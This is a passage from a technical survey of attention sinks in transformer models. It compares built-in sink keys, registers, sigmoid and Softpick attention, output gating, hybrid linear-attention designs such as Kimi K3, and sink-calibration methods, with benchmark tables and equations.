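The score of a learned key, unlike a constant $b$, changes with the query. In their 2024 study of massive activations, Sun and colleagues gave every head an extra key $k^*$ and value $v^*$, both stored as parameters:

$$o_i = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d}}\,v^* + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{e^{q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d}} + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

GPT-2 models trained this way did not develop massive activations. Gu and colleagues tested the design in their 60-million-parameter models against a learned token at the start of every input, like the one Xiao's team trained for streaming, and against the learned key described earlier, whose value is zero. The sink rates below use a threshold of 0.3.

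| Addition to the model | Sink rate, added key or token | Sink rate, first ordinary token | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% | At the first token |
| Learned token | 74% | 0% | At the learned token |
| Learned key and value in each head | 73% | 0.04% | None |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73% | 0% | None |

In all three designs, the sink moves from the first token to the built-in sink, and far more heads use the built-in sink than used the first token. Validation loss barely changed. The massive activations disappear only when each head has its own learned key, because the model then doesn't have to produce one. A learned token enters at the network's input, so the model still has to turn its vector into a suitable key in every later layer, and it does this with a massive activation.

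Gu and colleagues also tried sharing a single learned key and value among heads. The sink then tended to move back to the first token, but less so when the heads shared only a key and the value was zero. This is probably because one shared value vector can't be harmless to every head.

These results come from small models, and the benefit may not carry over to all larger ones. Zuhri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Louis Owen and colleagues, who found that learned keys and values did not reliably prevent massive activations. A built-in sink also doesn't make a model less dependent on sinks. When Gu and colleagues removed the learned parameters after training, no sink appeared at the first token instead, and performance fell sharply.

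### Registers in vision transformers

Image models also have a version of the learned token. Timothée Darcet and colleagues found in 2023 that large vision transformers turn a few patches of plain background into tokens with unusually long vectors, which show up as stray bright spots in attention maps. These tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch and instead carried information about the whole image, so the models seemed to be using these patches as working memory.

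The researchers added a few learned tokens, called registers, to every input and retrained the models. The long vectors then appeared at the registers instead of the patches, and the attention maps became much cleaner. This helps with tasks that need an accurate vector for every patch, such as locating objects.

So registers also move the sink instead of removing it. Unlike a learned score, which adds nothing to the output, a register can store information that later layers read. Deleting a register could therefore remove some of the model's information about the image, as well as a place to put unused attention.

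### Attention heads as experts

As in the volume-control account, a sink scales a head's output by the share of attention that goes to other tokens. With a learned sink score $b$, this share is

$$\sigma(\ell_i - b), \qquad \ell_i = \ln \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the example with four tokens at 0 and $b = 5$, the share is 0.026, so the head is almost switched off.

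*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compares this to a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a router sets how much each of many small networks, called experts, contributes. Here each head is an expert and the sink acts as the router. The comparison also holds for ordinary attention if the first token's value vector is close enough to zero to ignore.

The researchers tested that assumption by setting the first token's value to zero in trained Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-8B, doing this only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention left the average score on nine tests unchanged at 70.4%. Doing it in every head lowered the average to 64.1% and the score on the MMLU knowledge test from 75% to 50%, so the first token's value can matter a great deal in heads with weaker sinks. The researchers call the loss negligible, which is fair for Qwen3-14B, where the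 average fell by one point, but not for Qwen3-8B.

MoE models often come to rely on a few of their experts. The researchers report the same pattern in attention, which they call head collapse. In gpt-oss, Llama and Qwen models, a few heads in each layer were active on most tokens while many others hardly contributed, and activity was more uneven in larger models. To measure this, they averaged each head's activity over many tokens, then divided the standard deviation of a layer's averages by their mean. The result is 0 if all heads are equally active, and about 1.15 if four heads have averages of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

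They then added a penalty on the square of this number to the training loss. They trained models from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows the models' average scores on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Parameters | Softmax | Softmax + penalty | Learned score | Learned score + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.5% | 40.8% | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| 1 billion | 42.6% | 43.4% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
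| 2 billion | 45.5% | 46.8% | 46.4% | 46.5% |

The learned score, a built-in sink, raised the average by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points at every size. The penalty helped ordinary softmax slightly more than the learned score did. These differences are small, and results on individual tests rose or fell by more. At 1 billion parameters, for example, the learned score lowered accuracy on the HumanEval coding test from 11.0% to 5.5%.

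Applying the penalty to an existing model needs more care because the dominant heads are hard to change, so the others become more active to match them. The researchers therefore exempted the most active heads in each layer and balanced only the rest. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long reasoning problems, the penalty raised its average score from 56.5% to 59.0% on reasoning tests and from 40.5% to 44.0% on questions about long documents.

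Unequal heads aren't necessarily a fault, since the earlier pruning results suggest that a head can be idle most of the time and still be useful. The better evidence for head collapse is that, in the 2-billion-parameter models without the penalty, the same heads were active on every dataset. With the penalty, the active heads varied more between datasets, which looks more like specialisation than like heads being forced to do useless work.

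### Room for sharper attention

The same paper argues that moving the sink off the first token also makes attention more precise. To keep a first-token sink, the queries of later tokens have to point towards the first token's key, and the keys of ordinary tokens have to point away from it. This limits how well the head can distinguish ordinary tokens from one another. Two-dimensional plots fit this account, showing that queries and keys form two separate clusters in models with first-token sinks and spread out more in models with learned scores or output gates.

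The argument is plausible, but the plots compare different companies' models, which differ in many ways besides their sinks. A two-dimensional plot also discards most of the structure of vectors with about a hundred entries. The small gains in the table above are consistent with the argument but don't show that geometry caused them.

### Sigmoid attention

Built-in sinks keep the rule that all the weights, including the sink's, sum to 1. Sigmoid attention drops the rule. Each weight depends only on its own score:

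$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sigma(s_{ij})\,v_j$$

Four tokens that score −5 get weights of 0.0067 each, and the head outputs almost nothing without a sink of any kind.

Gu and colleagues tested whether sinks form because attention weights must sum to 1. They trained the same small model with sigmoid attention, once dividing the weights by their sum and once leaving them as they were. They also tried ELU + 1, another function that gives every token a positive weight. To measure sinks in the models trained without the sum-to-1 rule, they rescaled the weights afterwards to sum to 1.

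| Function | Weights forced to sum to 1 | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| ELU + 1 | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |

The two sigmoid rows differ only in whether they include the division, and the sink appears only in the row that does. This agrees with the earlier results for ReLU attention and shows that the shape of the softmax function does not cause the sink.

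At 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45% to 2.5%, and the model had no massive activations. Later fine-tuning was stable. Validation loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax. This gap is not alarming by itself, but it reverses the small advantage sigmoid attention had at 60 million parameters, and Gu and colleagues did not train any models larger than 1 billion parameters.

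Sigmoid attention also removes the competition between tokens. Under softmax, raising a relevant token's score lowers the weights of all the others, whereas sigmoid attention leaves those weights unchanged and limits each token's weight to at most 1. A thousand irrelevant tokens with scores of −5 have a combined weight of 6.7, which could outweigh one relevant token unless their value vectors cancel. A head that works on long inputs therefore has to learn much lower scores for irrelevant tokens.

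### Softpick

Softpick tries to keep the competition while letting a head output exactly zero:

$$\text{Softpick}(x)_i = \frac{\max(e^{x_i}-1,\;0)}{\sum_j |e^{x_j}-1|}$$

Any token with a score of zero or less gets no attention but still adds to the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than 1. If all the scores are negative, the output is zero.

The absolute value makes negative scores add to the denominator. Zuhri and colleagues first tried a version in which negative scores added nothing to the numerator or the denominator. The weights again summed to 1 whenever any token had a positive score, and 26% of heads had sinks in the short runs. Training also got worse over time, probably because tokens with negative scores received no gradient and some heads never recovered from outputting zero.

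They then trained full models with 340 million parameters on 52 billion tokens and models with 1.8 billion parameters on 104 billion tokens. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and SciQ consists of science questions.

| Measure | Softmax, 340M | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink rate | 63% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Kurtosis of activations | 33,511 | 341 | 74,457 | 2,193 |
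| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 23.9 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| SciQ accuracy | 83.2% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 87.0% |

The sink disappears at both sizes and doesn't move elsewhere in the attention maps. More than 95% of the attention weights are exactly zero. The smaller model matched its softmax counterpart and was more accurate than it after quantization. The larger model was clearly worse than its counterpart, which is a bad sign for a method meant for large models. However, Zuhri and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for softmax without searching for better ones.

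They suggest two reasons. One is that Softpick gives relevant tokens too little weight in long inputs. Suppose one token scores 2 and a hundred irrelevant ones score −5. Softmax gives the relevant token 92% of the attention. Softpick gives it only 6%, because each irrelevant token adds 0.99 to the denominator. Lowering the irrelevant scores further, which would sharpen a softmax head's attention, makes this slightly worse. The retrieval results fit this explanation loosely. When a passkey was hidden in about 2,000 tokens of text, the Softpick model found it 91% of the time and the softmax model 97%. At about 3,000 tokens, Softpick was 2 percentage points ahead.

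The other reason is dead heads. The derivative of weight $i$ (written $p_i$) with respect to score $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k |e^{x_k}-1|}\Big(\delta_{ij}\,\text{step}(x_i) - \text{sign}(x_j)\,p_i\Big)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and the step function is 1 for positive scores and 0 for the rest. If all the scores are negative, every $p_i$ and every step is zero, so the whole derivative is zero. A head that is switched off for a token learns nothing from that token. The absolute value helps only when at least one score is positive.

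Zuhri and colleagues counted a head as dead if its output was essentially zero on at least 95% of tokens. After 10,000 steps, 17% of heads in the small model and 43% in the large one were dead. By the end of training, these shares had fallen to 9% and 21%, so longer training might revive more heads.

Deleting the dead heads raised perplexity from 26 to 65 in the small model, but only from 20.9 to 21.5 in the large one. The small model's "dead" heads were evidently doing something important on the few tokens that activated them. In the large model, deleting the half of all heads whose output was nearly always below 0.01 did about as little harm. Those heads were wasted, so dead heads are a believable cause of the larger model's poor results.

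### Kernels and retraining

Changing softmax also means changing the software that computes it. FlashAttention works through the tokens in blocks and keeps running totals, so a new function has to fit that procedure. Softpick does, and its developers wrote a version of FlashAttention for it.

Standard FlashAttention code doesn't directly support a learned sink score, and some implementations fall back on slower separate operations. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* avoids this by running ordinary FlashAttention, which already calculates $\ell_i$, and then multiplying each head's output by $\sigma(\ell_i - b)$. This gives exactly the same result as including the sink score in the softmax. Measured training time rose by less than 2%, including the balancing penalty.

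Retraining is a much larger drawback, and Miller acknowledged that softmax-1 would require it. Switching a trained model to softmax-1 would leave some heads almost unchanged and nearly turn others off, depending on the overall level of their scores. In the idle head from the first worked example, the sink's weight would fall only from 97.4% to 96.7%, so the head would keep using its old sink. But softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores, so another head could have every score 10 points lower and behave identically before the switch. Softmax-1 would cut that head's total attention to 0.7%.

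## Gated attention and models without sinks

Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which can switch the output off directly. In a 15-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model also predicted text better. Much of that improvement seems to come from something other than the loss of the sink. Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 combine such gates with linear-attention layers, which have no softmax and so don't need a sink. Gated models handled long texts only slightly better than standard ones within the input length they were trained on, but much better after engineers stretched the position encoding to reach longer texts.

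### How a gate produces a no-op

The gate acts after softmax has set the attention weights and the head has summed the values. If $o_i$ is a head's output at token $i$, the gated output is

$$z_i = \sigma(x_i W_g), \qquad \tilde{o}_i = z_i \odot o_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the token's normalised vector as it enters the attention layer, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An elementwise gate has a separate value for each entry of the head's output, while a headwise gate has one value for the whole head.

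Without a sink, the idle head from the first worked example gives each of the four irrelevant tokens 25% of its attention, and its output has a length of up to 1. If $x_i W_g$ is −3.5, the gate is about 0.03 and reduces that length to at most 0.03, below the maximum of 0.075 with the sink. At a token where the head's output is useful, $x_i W_g$ could be 3.5, and the gate would let 97% of the output through.

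A sink with a weight of 0.97 has the same effect as a headwise gate of 0.03, but the gate scales the head's output directly. The gate has two advantages over the built-in sinks and softmax replacements described earlier. It depends on the current token, unlike a constant sink score. It also works equally well on long inputs, because it shrinks the average of a thousand irrelevant values as much as the average of four.

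### Where the gate works best

In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues used a gate to make small models easier to quantize. Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested the idea at a much larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), with over 30 variants of two kinds of model: a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token, and an ordinary dense model with 1.7 billion parameters. The longest training runs used 3.5 trillion tokens, but the main comparison of gates used the mixture-of-experts model and 400 billion tokens.

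The table shows perplexity on held-out text and accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Because a gate adds parameters, two rows show ungated models with extra parameters.

| Change to the model | Parameters added (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8% | 52.9% |
| 16 more query heads per layer | 201 | 5.953 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| 4 more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.8% | 52.5% |
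| Gate on queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.7% | 54.0% |
| Gate on keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.2% | 50.5% |
| Gate on values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.2% | 54.0% |
| Elementwise gate on head outputs | 201 | 5.761 | 60.8% | 55.3% |
| Headwise gate on head outputs | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.1% | 54.4% |
| Gate after the heads are combined | 100 | 6.017 | 59.4% | 50.9% |

Gating the head outputs worked best. The headwise version added 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity more than adding 400 million parameters of extra experts did. Multiplying the output by the gate worked better than adding a learned term to it (perplexity 5.821), and a sigmoid worked better than SiLU (5.822). The gates increased training time by less than 2%.

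### Which gates remove the sink

Qiu and colleagues also measured the first token's average share of attention and the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Head outputs, elementwise | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Head outputs, headwise | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
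| Head outputs, same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Head outputs, same gate for all tokens | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Head outputs, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate and that gate depends on the current token and can close almost completely. In layer 21, where the sink was strong, the first token's share of attention fell from 83% to 4%. A gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 can at most halve a head's output, so the head still needs a sink to output almost nothing, and 45.1% of the attention stayed on the first token.

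The shared gate and the value gate each reduce attention to the first token by about a third, according to the paper's table, although its text says they don't reduce it. Their effect on activations is much larger. The value gate cut the largest activation by 88% but left most of the sink in place, which is further evidence that sinks don't need massive activations.

A value gate is less effective against sinks than an output gate because it depends on the token being read. If token 5's gated value is small, it is small for every later token. A head that must read token 5 at one position and ignore it at another can't do this with the value gate, so it still needs another token to attend to when it ignores token 5. Ran-Milo's proof that some heads need a sink relies on the same conflict. An output gate avoids the conflict because it depends on the token receiving the head's output, so it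 can be large at one position and small at another.

The size of the head outputs suggests that the gate keeps updates to the residual stream small, as a sink does in the ungated model. In the gated model, these outputs averaged 0.71 in absolute value before the gate and 0.05 after it, which was close to the average in the ungated model.

Kim and colleagues list another gate, Value-State Gated Attention, which Rui Bu and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which gates the value states directly. Its design differs from that of the value gate in the table, so the sink that remains with the table's gate isn't evidence of how well Value-State Gated Attention works.

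### Why gated models predict better

The table shows that gating can improve text prediction without a matching drop in attention to the first token. The gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 left the sink almost intact and still produced nearly half of the perplexity improvement. The shared gate produced 85% of the improvement with 30.1% of the attention still on the first token.

Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to non-linearity. In standard attention, a value matrix $W_V$ turns each token's vector into a value, and an output matrix $W_O$ turns the weighted sum of values into an update to the residual stream. Nothing non-linear happens between these two steps, so they amount to a single matrix:

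$$\Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

$W_V$ and $W_O$ combine into a large matrix, but its rank is at most 128, the head's dimension, which limits what it can express. A gate between $W_V$ and $W_O$ prevents them from merging. This explains why gates on values and head outputs helped and a gate placed after $W_O$ did not.

Another test supports this explanation. The researchers applied RMSNorm to each head's output instead of adding a gate, and perplexity fell to 5.847, about two-thirds of the improvement the gate gave. RMSNorm rescales its input to a standard length, which should make it harder for a head to output almost nothing, so the improvement must come from something else.

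The remaining improvement probably depends on gates that can close. The ordinary elementwise gate reached 5.761, and the version that couldn't go below 0.5 reached 5.900. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the sink's effect, because a gate that can close also removes irrelevant material more precisely than a sink can. It can block some entries of a head's output and pass others, whereas a sink scales them all by the same factor.

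### Training stability

Gates also make training more stable. Qiu and colleagues compared gated and standard models with 1.7 billion parameters, narrowing the feed-forward networks to keep the number of parameters the same. The gated model had far fewer loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training. It also performed slightly better after 3.5 trillion tokens, with a perplexity of 6.13 compared with 6.18 for the standard model, and an MMLU score of 59.6% compared with 59.1%.

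The benefit was larger in a deeper, 48-layer version trained on 1 trillion tokens. At a learning rate of 0.0053, the gate lowered perplexity from 7.36 to 7.10. The gate also made it possible to train at a higher learning rate. At 0.008, training of the standard model failed, while the gated model's perplexity improved slightly to 7.08. The gated model scored 39.7% on GSM8K at that rate, compared with 32.2% for the standard model at the lower rate.

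The researchers suggest that smaller activations explain the stability, since 16-bit arithmetic rounds large numbers coarsely. This does not seem to be the full explanation, because training still failed to converge at the higher learning rate when they clipped the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers at 300 or 100. In runs on 400 billion tokens, sandwich normalisation did make training stable at that rate, but its perplexity of 7.41 was barely better than the standard model's best of 7.42. The gated model reached 7.29 at the lower rate.

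### When some attention remains

A gated model still gives the first token some attention. In a November 2026 analysis, Kim and colleagues examine how the gate changes the effect of that attention on the heads' outputs and on the gradients during training.

For the outputs, they compare every pair of tokens in a text. If the rows of $Y$ are the attention outputs of $n$ tokens, each with $d$ entries, then the matrix

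$$C = \frac{1}{d}\,Y Y^\top$$

records how similar the outputs are. Suppose for a moment that the value vectors are random noise with variance $s^2$. Then $C$ is approximately

$$C \approx s^2 \sum_j a_j a_j^\top$$

where $a_j$ lists the attention weights that all the tokens give to token $j$. If 512 tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.9, the squared length of $a_1$ is about 415, while all the other lists together contribute very little. A single pattern then dominates the matrix and appears as one very large eigenvalue, which is a measure of how much variation lies along one direction. This is the "spectral spike" in the paper's title.

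According to random matrix theory, if $Y$ were pure noise with a variance of 1, nearly all eigenvalues would lie below $(1+\sqrt{n/d})^2$. This limit is 2.25 for 512 tokens with 2,048 entries each, and larger eigenvalues indicate some shared structure. Kim and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model in which the largest eigenvalue averaged 18 times the limit. In a matching gated model, it averaged 12 times the limit after the gate. The gate weakens the dominant pattern but leaves a lot of structure, some of which presumably comes from the text.

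Value vectors in trained models have structure, and sinks usually have unusually short ones. Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters by shuffling the value vectors among the tokens while keeping the attention weights fixed. In an ungated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, shuffling raised the match between the dominant pattern and the sinks' attention from 0.06 to 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the pattern doesn't depend on a special value vector at the sink. The increase also fits the no-op account, since shuffling would give the sink a value vector of ordinary length, and attention to it would then have a larger effect on the output.

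Their theorem proves that the gate can't strengthen a sink's pattern. No gate value exceeds 1, so the same is true of any pattern, and the theorem doesn't show that the gate targets sinks. The measurements are mixed on whether it does. The gated Qwen model kept 4.7% of the raw size of the patterns most closely aligned with sinks and 4.4% for the least aligned, so the gate shrank both about equally. A difference appeared only after the researchers rescaled each output dimension to the same variance, with 74% kept for the most aligned patterns and 95% for the least aligned. This difference mostly disappeared when they replaced the elementwise gate with its average, so it depends on the gate treating dimensions differently.

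The argument about gradients is simpler. The gate also multiplies each of the gradients that reach a sink's value vector during training:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{i=j}^{T} \alpha_{ij}\,(z_i \odot g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is now the gradient at the gated output. In the earlier example of a gradient sink, the weights on the first token's gradients added up to 1,843. If every gate value were 0.116, the average in the 15-billion-parameter model, the total would fall to 214 without any change in attention.

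Kim and colleagues measured the gate's effect on the first token's gradient in the gated Qwen model. They held the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and recalculated the gradient with and without the gate. The gate made the gradient much smaller across the layers. In the Pythia models, the gradient at the first token's value fell from 25 times the average for other tokens to 6 times. Attention to the first token fell from 8.4% to 1.3%, and the average largest activation fell from 320 to 67. A pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar reductions in attention and gradients.

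Weak sinks can still form in gated models. When the researchers inserted an end-of-text marker three-quarters of the way through an input, it was the strongest sink in the gated Pythia model 99% of the time. It received 8.6% of the attention and its gradient was 8 times the average, compared with 23.7% and 21 times in the ungated model. The term "attention-sink-free" in the 2025 paper's title is therefore a slight exaggeration.

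### Hybrids with linear attention

Qiu and colleagues report that the Qwen team adopted their most effective version, the gate on head outputs, in Qwen3-Next. Most of that model's attention layers are a different kind, Gated DeltaNet, which has no softmax.

A linear-attention layer such as Gated DeltaNet doesn't store a key and a value for every earlier token. It keeps one matrix of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token. The update rule in *SWGDN* (2026) can be written as

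$$r_t = \lambda_t S_{t-1} k_t, \qquad S_t = \lambda_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - r_t)\,k_t^\top$$

1. The layer multiplies the old state by $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1, so old information fades.
2. It looks up what the faded state would return for the new key, which is $r_t$.
3. It compares this with the new value and writes the difference into the state, with a strength of $\beta_t$.

The layer computes its output by multiplying the state by the current query. The output doesn't have to be an average of earlier values. For example, if the state holds a single value stored under the key (1, 0), the query (0, 1) gives an output of zero. A head can therefore do nothing by producing a query that matches none of the stored keys, so no token has to absorb unused attention.

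Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, combines both ideas. Its model card lists 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use "Gated MLA". Kimi Delta Attention resembles Gated DeltaNet but has a separate decay for each row of the state, which gives it finer control over what to forget (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). MLA stands for multi-head latent attention, a form of softmax attention that compresses the keys and values. SGLang, which develops software for running language models, describes K3's version as global softmax attention with an output gate.

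Only the 24 softmax layers, about a quarter of the total, can have a sink in the usual sense. The AliceAI model also has three linear layers for each full-attention layer, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the most common share of global layers among 2026 models is about one in four. The design is used mainly to save memory, because only the global layers have a cache that grows with the input. The same paper calculates that K3's cache takes 22.9 GiB for a million tokens, about a thirteenth of what Llama 3.1 70B would need.

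A model with few softmax layers can still have sinks in those layers. For example, most heads in Jamba's few attention layers have sinks. The average attention to the first token also depends on which layers are counted. If K3's 24 softmax layers each gave the first token 46.7% of their attention, counting the other 69 layers as zero would lower the average to 12%. The gate might remove the sinks from K3's softmax layers, but the public descriptions of K3 don't include a measurement of this. In the launch post, Kimi (2026) credits Gated MLA with improving "attention selectivity", which is a claim about quality rather than about sinks specifically.

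According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers but changes the 24 softmax layers to a gated form of sparse attention. Each query in those layers attends to at most 2,048 selected tokens. As in MiniMax's method, any remaining sink then competes with far fewer tokens, although the selection step could also leave out the first token.

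### A test in very small models

In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues tested whether designs like K3's remove sinks. They built a set of measurements called SinkProbe and applied it to four small models trained on a laptop, each with eight layers and about 1 million parameters. The task was to find a value hidden among filler symbols. The hybrid models had three linear layers for each gated softmax layer. One hybrid also had attention residuals, a feature of K3 that replaces the running total in the residual stream with a weighted selection from earlier blocks of layers.

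The table shows averages over three training runs, at the training length of 96 tokens. Attention to the first token is averaged over softmax layers only.

| Model | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 31.6% | 74.9 | 32.0% |
| Softmax with gate | 26.1% | 36.2 | 28.1% |
| Hybrid | 18.3% | 97.9 | 6.0% |
| Hybrid with attention residuals | 20.2% | 38.9 | 5.7% |

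The gate halved the largest activation, but attention to the first token fell much less than in the 15-billion-parameter model. The fall could easily be chance, since the three runs of the plain softmax model gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. The gate was also still mostly open after 1,500 training steps, with an average value of 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the large model, so it couldn't produce a no-op. The large model whose gate couldn't go below 0.5 gave a similar result.

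The hybrid results are even less informative. Random guessing would give 8.3% correct answers, so neither hybrid learned the task. Rizwan and colleagues attribute this to their simplified linear layer, which left out the comparison between old and new values in step 3 above. They tested inputs of at most 768 tokens, and they say that experiments on models this small can't settle whether K3 has a sink. The experiment shows that adding a gate doesn't guarantee a weaker sink, but it provides almost no evidence about K3.

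In a separate, more useful control, training the plain softmax model only to answer the final question, instead of to predict every token, reduced attention to the first token from 31.6% to 4.9%. All three runs were within half a percentage point of each other, and the model answered about as many questions correctly. This fits the no-op account, because training puts little pressure on a head to learn a no-op at positions where its output doesn't affect the loss. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective produces the sink and the architecture does not. But the control doesn't show that the architecture plays no part, because it used softmax throughout. Other experiments removed sinks by changing only the attention function.

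They also published a plan for testing K3 itself on inputs of up to a million tokens. They will count the sink as fixed if the first token receives less than 5% of the attention at every length, and as not fixed if it receives more than 20% at any length.

### Does removing sinks help with long inputs?

If a sink takes up attention that a model needs to find information, removing it should help most on long texts. Qiu and colleagues tested this with models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. They trained the models further on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the maximum length to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which slows down the rotations in rotary position embedding. The table shows scores on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks at different lengths.

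| Input length | Standard, before stretching | Gated, before stretching | Standard, after stretching | Gated, after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 8,000 | 85.9 | 87.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Later papers quote the 27-point gap at 128,000 tokens, but the results at 32,000 tokens explain more. Before stretching, the two models were only 0.3 points apart at 32,000 tokens, so the sink did the standard model little or no harm. After stretching, the standard model lost 42 points at this same length, and the gated model lost 7. Most of the standard model's loss therefore came from changing the position encoding, not from the length of the input. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the standard model lost only another 6 points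 and the gated model lost 14, though the standard model started from a much lower score.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the standard model relies on its sink to adjust its attention, and that the sink can't adapt to YaRN's new rotations without further training. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. Their suggestion is plausible because a sink depends on the first token's key lining up closely with later queries, and rotary embedding rotates both. The gate is computed from the token's vector before any rotation, so YaRN doesn't affect it directly.

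The experiment also can't separate the effect of the missing sink from the gate's other effects, such as the added non-linearity. A good test would be to use YaRN to extend the context of a model whose gate can't go below 0.5, since that model keeps its sink. If it then performed as well as the fully gated model, the sink would not be the problem. Training both models directly on 128,000-token sequences would show whether the gate still helps when the position encoding isn't changed after training.

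SinkProbe adds little evidence here. Rizwan and colleagues report that at 768 tokens, their gated model favoured information near the end of the input more strongly than the ungated one. But their results for each quarter of the input suggest the opposite. The gated model found 35.7% of the answers in the first quarter and 35.9% of those in the last, while the ungated model found 20.6% and 35.8%. A model could also score 25% by returning any value it had seen.

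The advantage that gated models showed after context extension may not apply to Kimi K3. Raschka notes that K3 has no position embeddings in any layer, so it has no rotations to slow down for longer inputs.

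## Effects on reasoning and factual accuracy

Researchers have raised accuracy without retraining a model by changing either how much attention the sink receives or what information it carries. The gains over ordinary step-by-step prompting are usually a few percentage points, and several larger ones come from comparisons with weak baselines. These experiments show that adjusting the sink can improve accuracy, but not that an unmodified sink makes answers worse. Most studies of long reasoning measure attention in general rather than attention to the sink. The evidence that sinks cause hallucination in vision-language models is also weak.

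### Reducing attention to later sinks

Zhongzhi Yu and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind in 2024, in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*. They counted a token as a sink if it received more than five times the average attention. In Llama2-7B-chat, BOS made up 48% of the sinks they found, periods 29% and line breaks 19%.

In selected heads, the Attention Calibration Technique (ACT) multiplies the weight on each sink after the first token by a constant below 1, then shares the freed weight among the non-sink tokens in proportion to their existing weights. It does not change the first token's weight. Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to BOS, 30% to a period that acts as a sink and 20% to ordinary tokens. With a constant of 0.4, the period drops to 12% and the ordinary tokens rise to 38%.

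Yu and colleagues calibrated one attention head at a time and measured accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test. Accuracy rose for about 77% of heads, and the largest drop was 0.39 percentage points. If calibration had no effect, about half the heads should have improved by chance, so later sinks probably do a little harm in many heads. ACT uses a small set of labelled examples to choose which heads to calibrate.

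On seven multiple-choice tests, ACT raised the average score of Llama-30B from 61.9% to 69.2%, and that of Llama2-13B-chat from 65.8% to 68.4%. About two-thirds of Llama2-13B-chat's gain came from one test, COPA, where its score rose by 12 points. When the prompt contained five worked examples, Llama2-13B-chat gained only 0.3 points. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer to give, so ACT may partly have been making up for their absence.

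### Scaling attention to the first token

Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, adjusted the first token instead. They multiply its attention weight $\alpha_s$ by a factor $\gamma$ and rescale all the weights to sum to 1:

$$\alpha_s' = \frac{\gamma\,\alpha_s}{D}, \qquad \alpha_j' = \frac{\alpha_j}{D}, \qquad D = 1 + (\gamma - 1)\,\alpha_s$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of any other token. The method uses labelled examples to find which heads do better with more attention on the first token and which do better with less, then applies one factor to the larger group. A second version gave similar results without labels, by picking the setting that makes the model's next-token predictions most confident.

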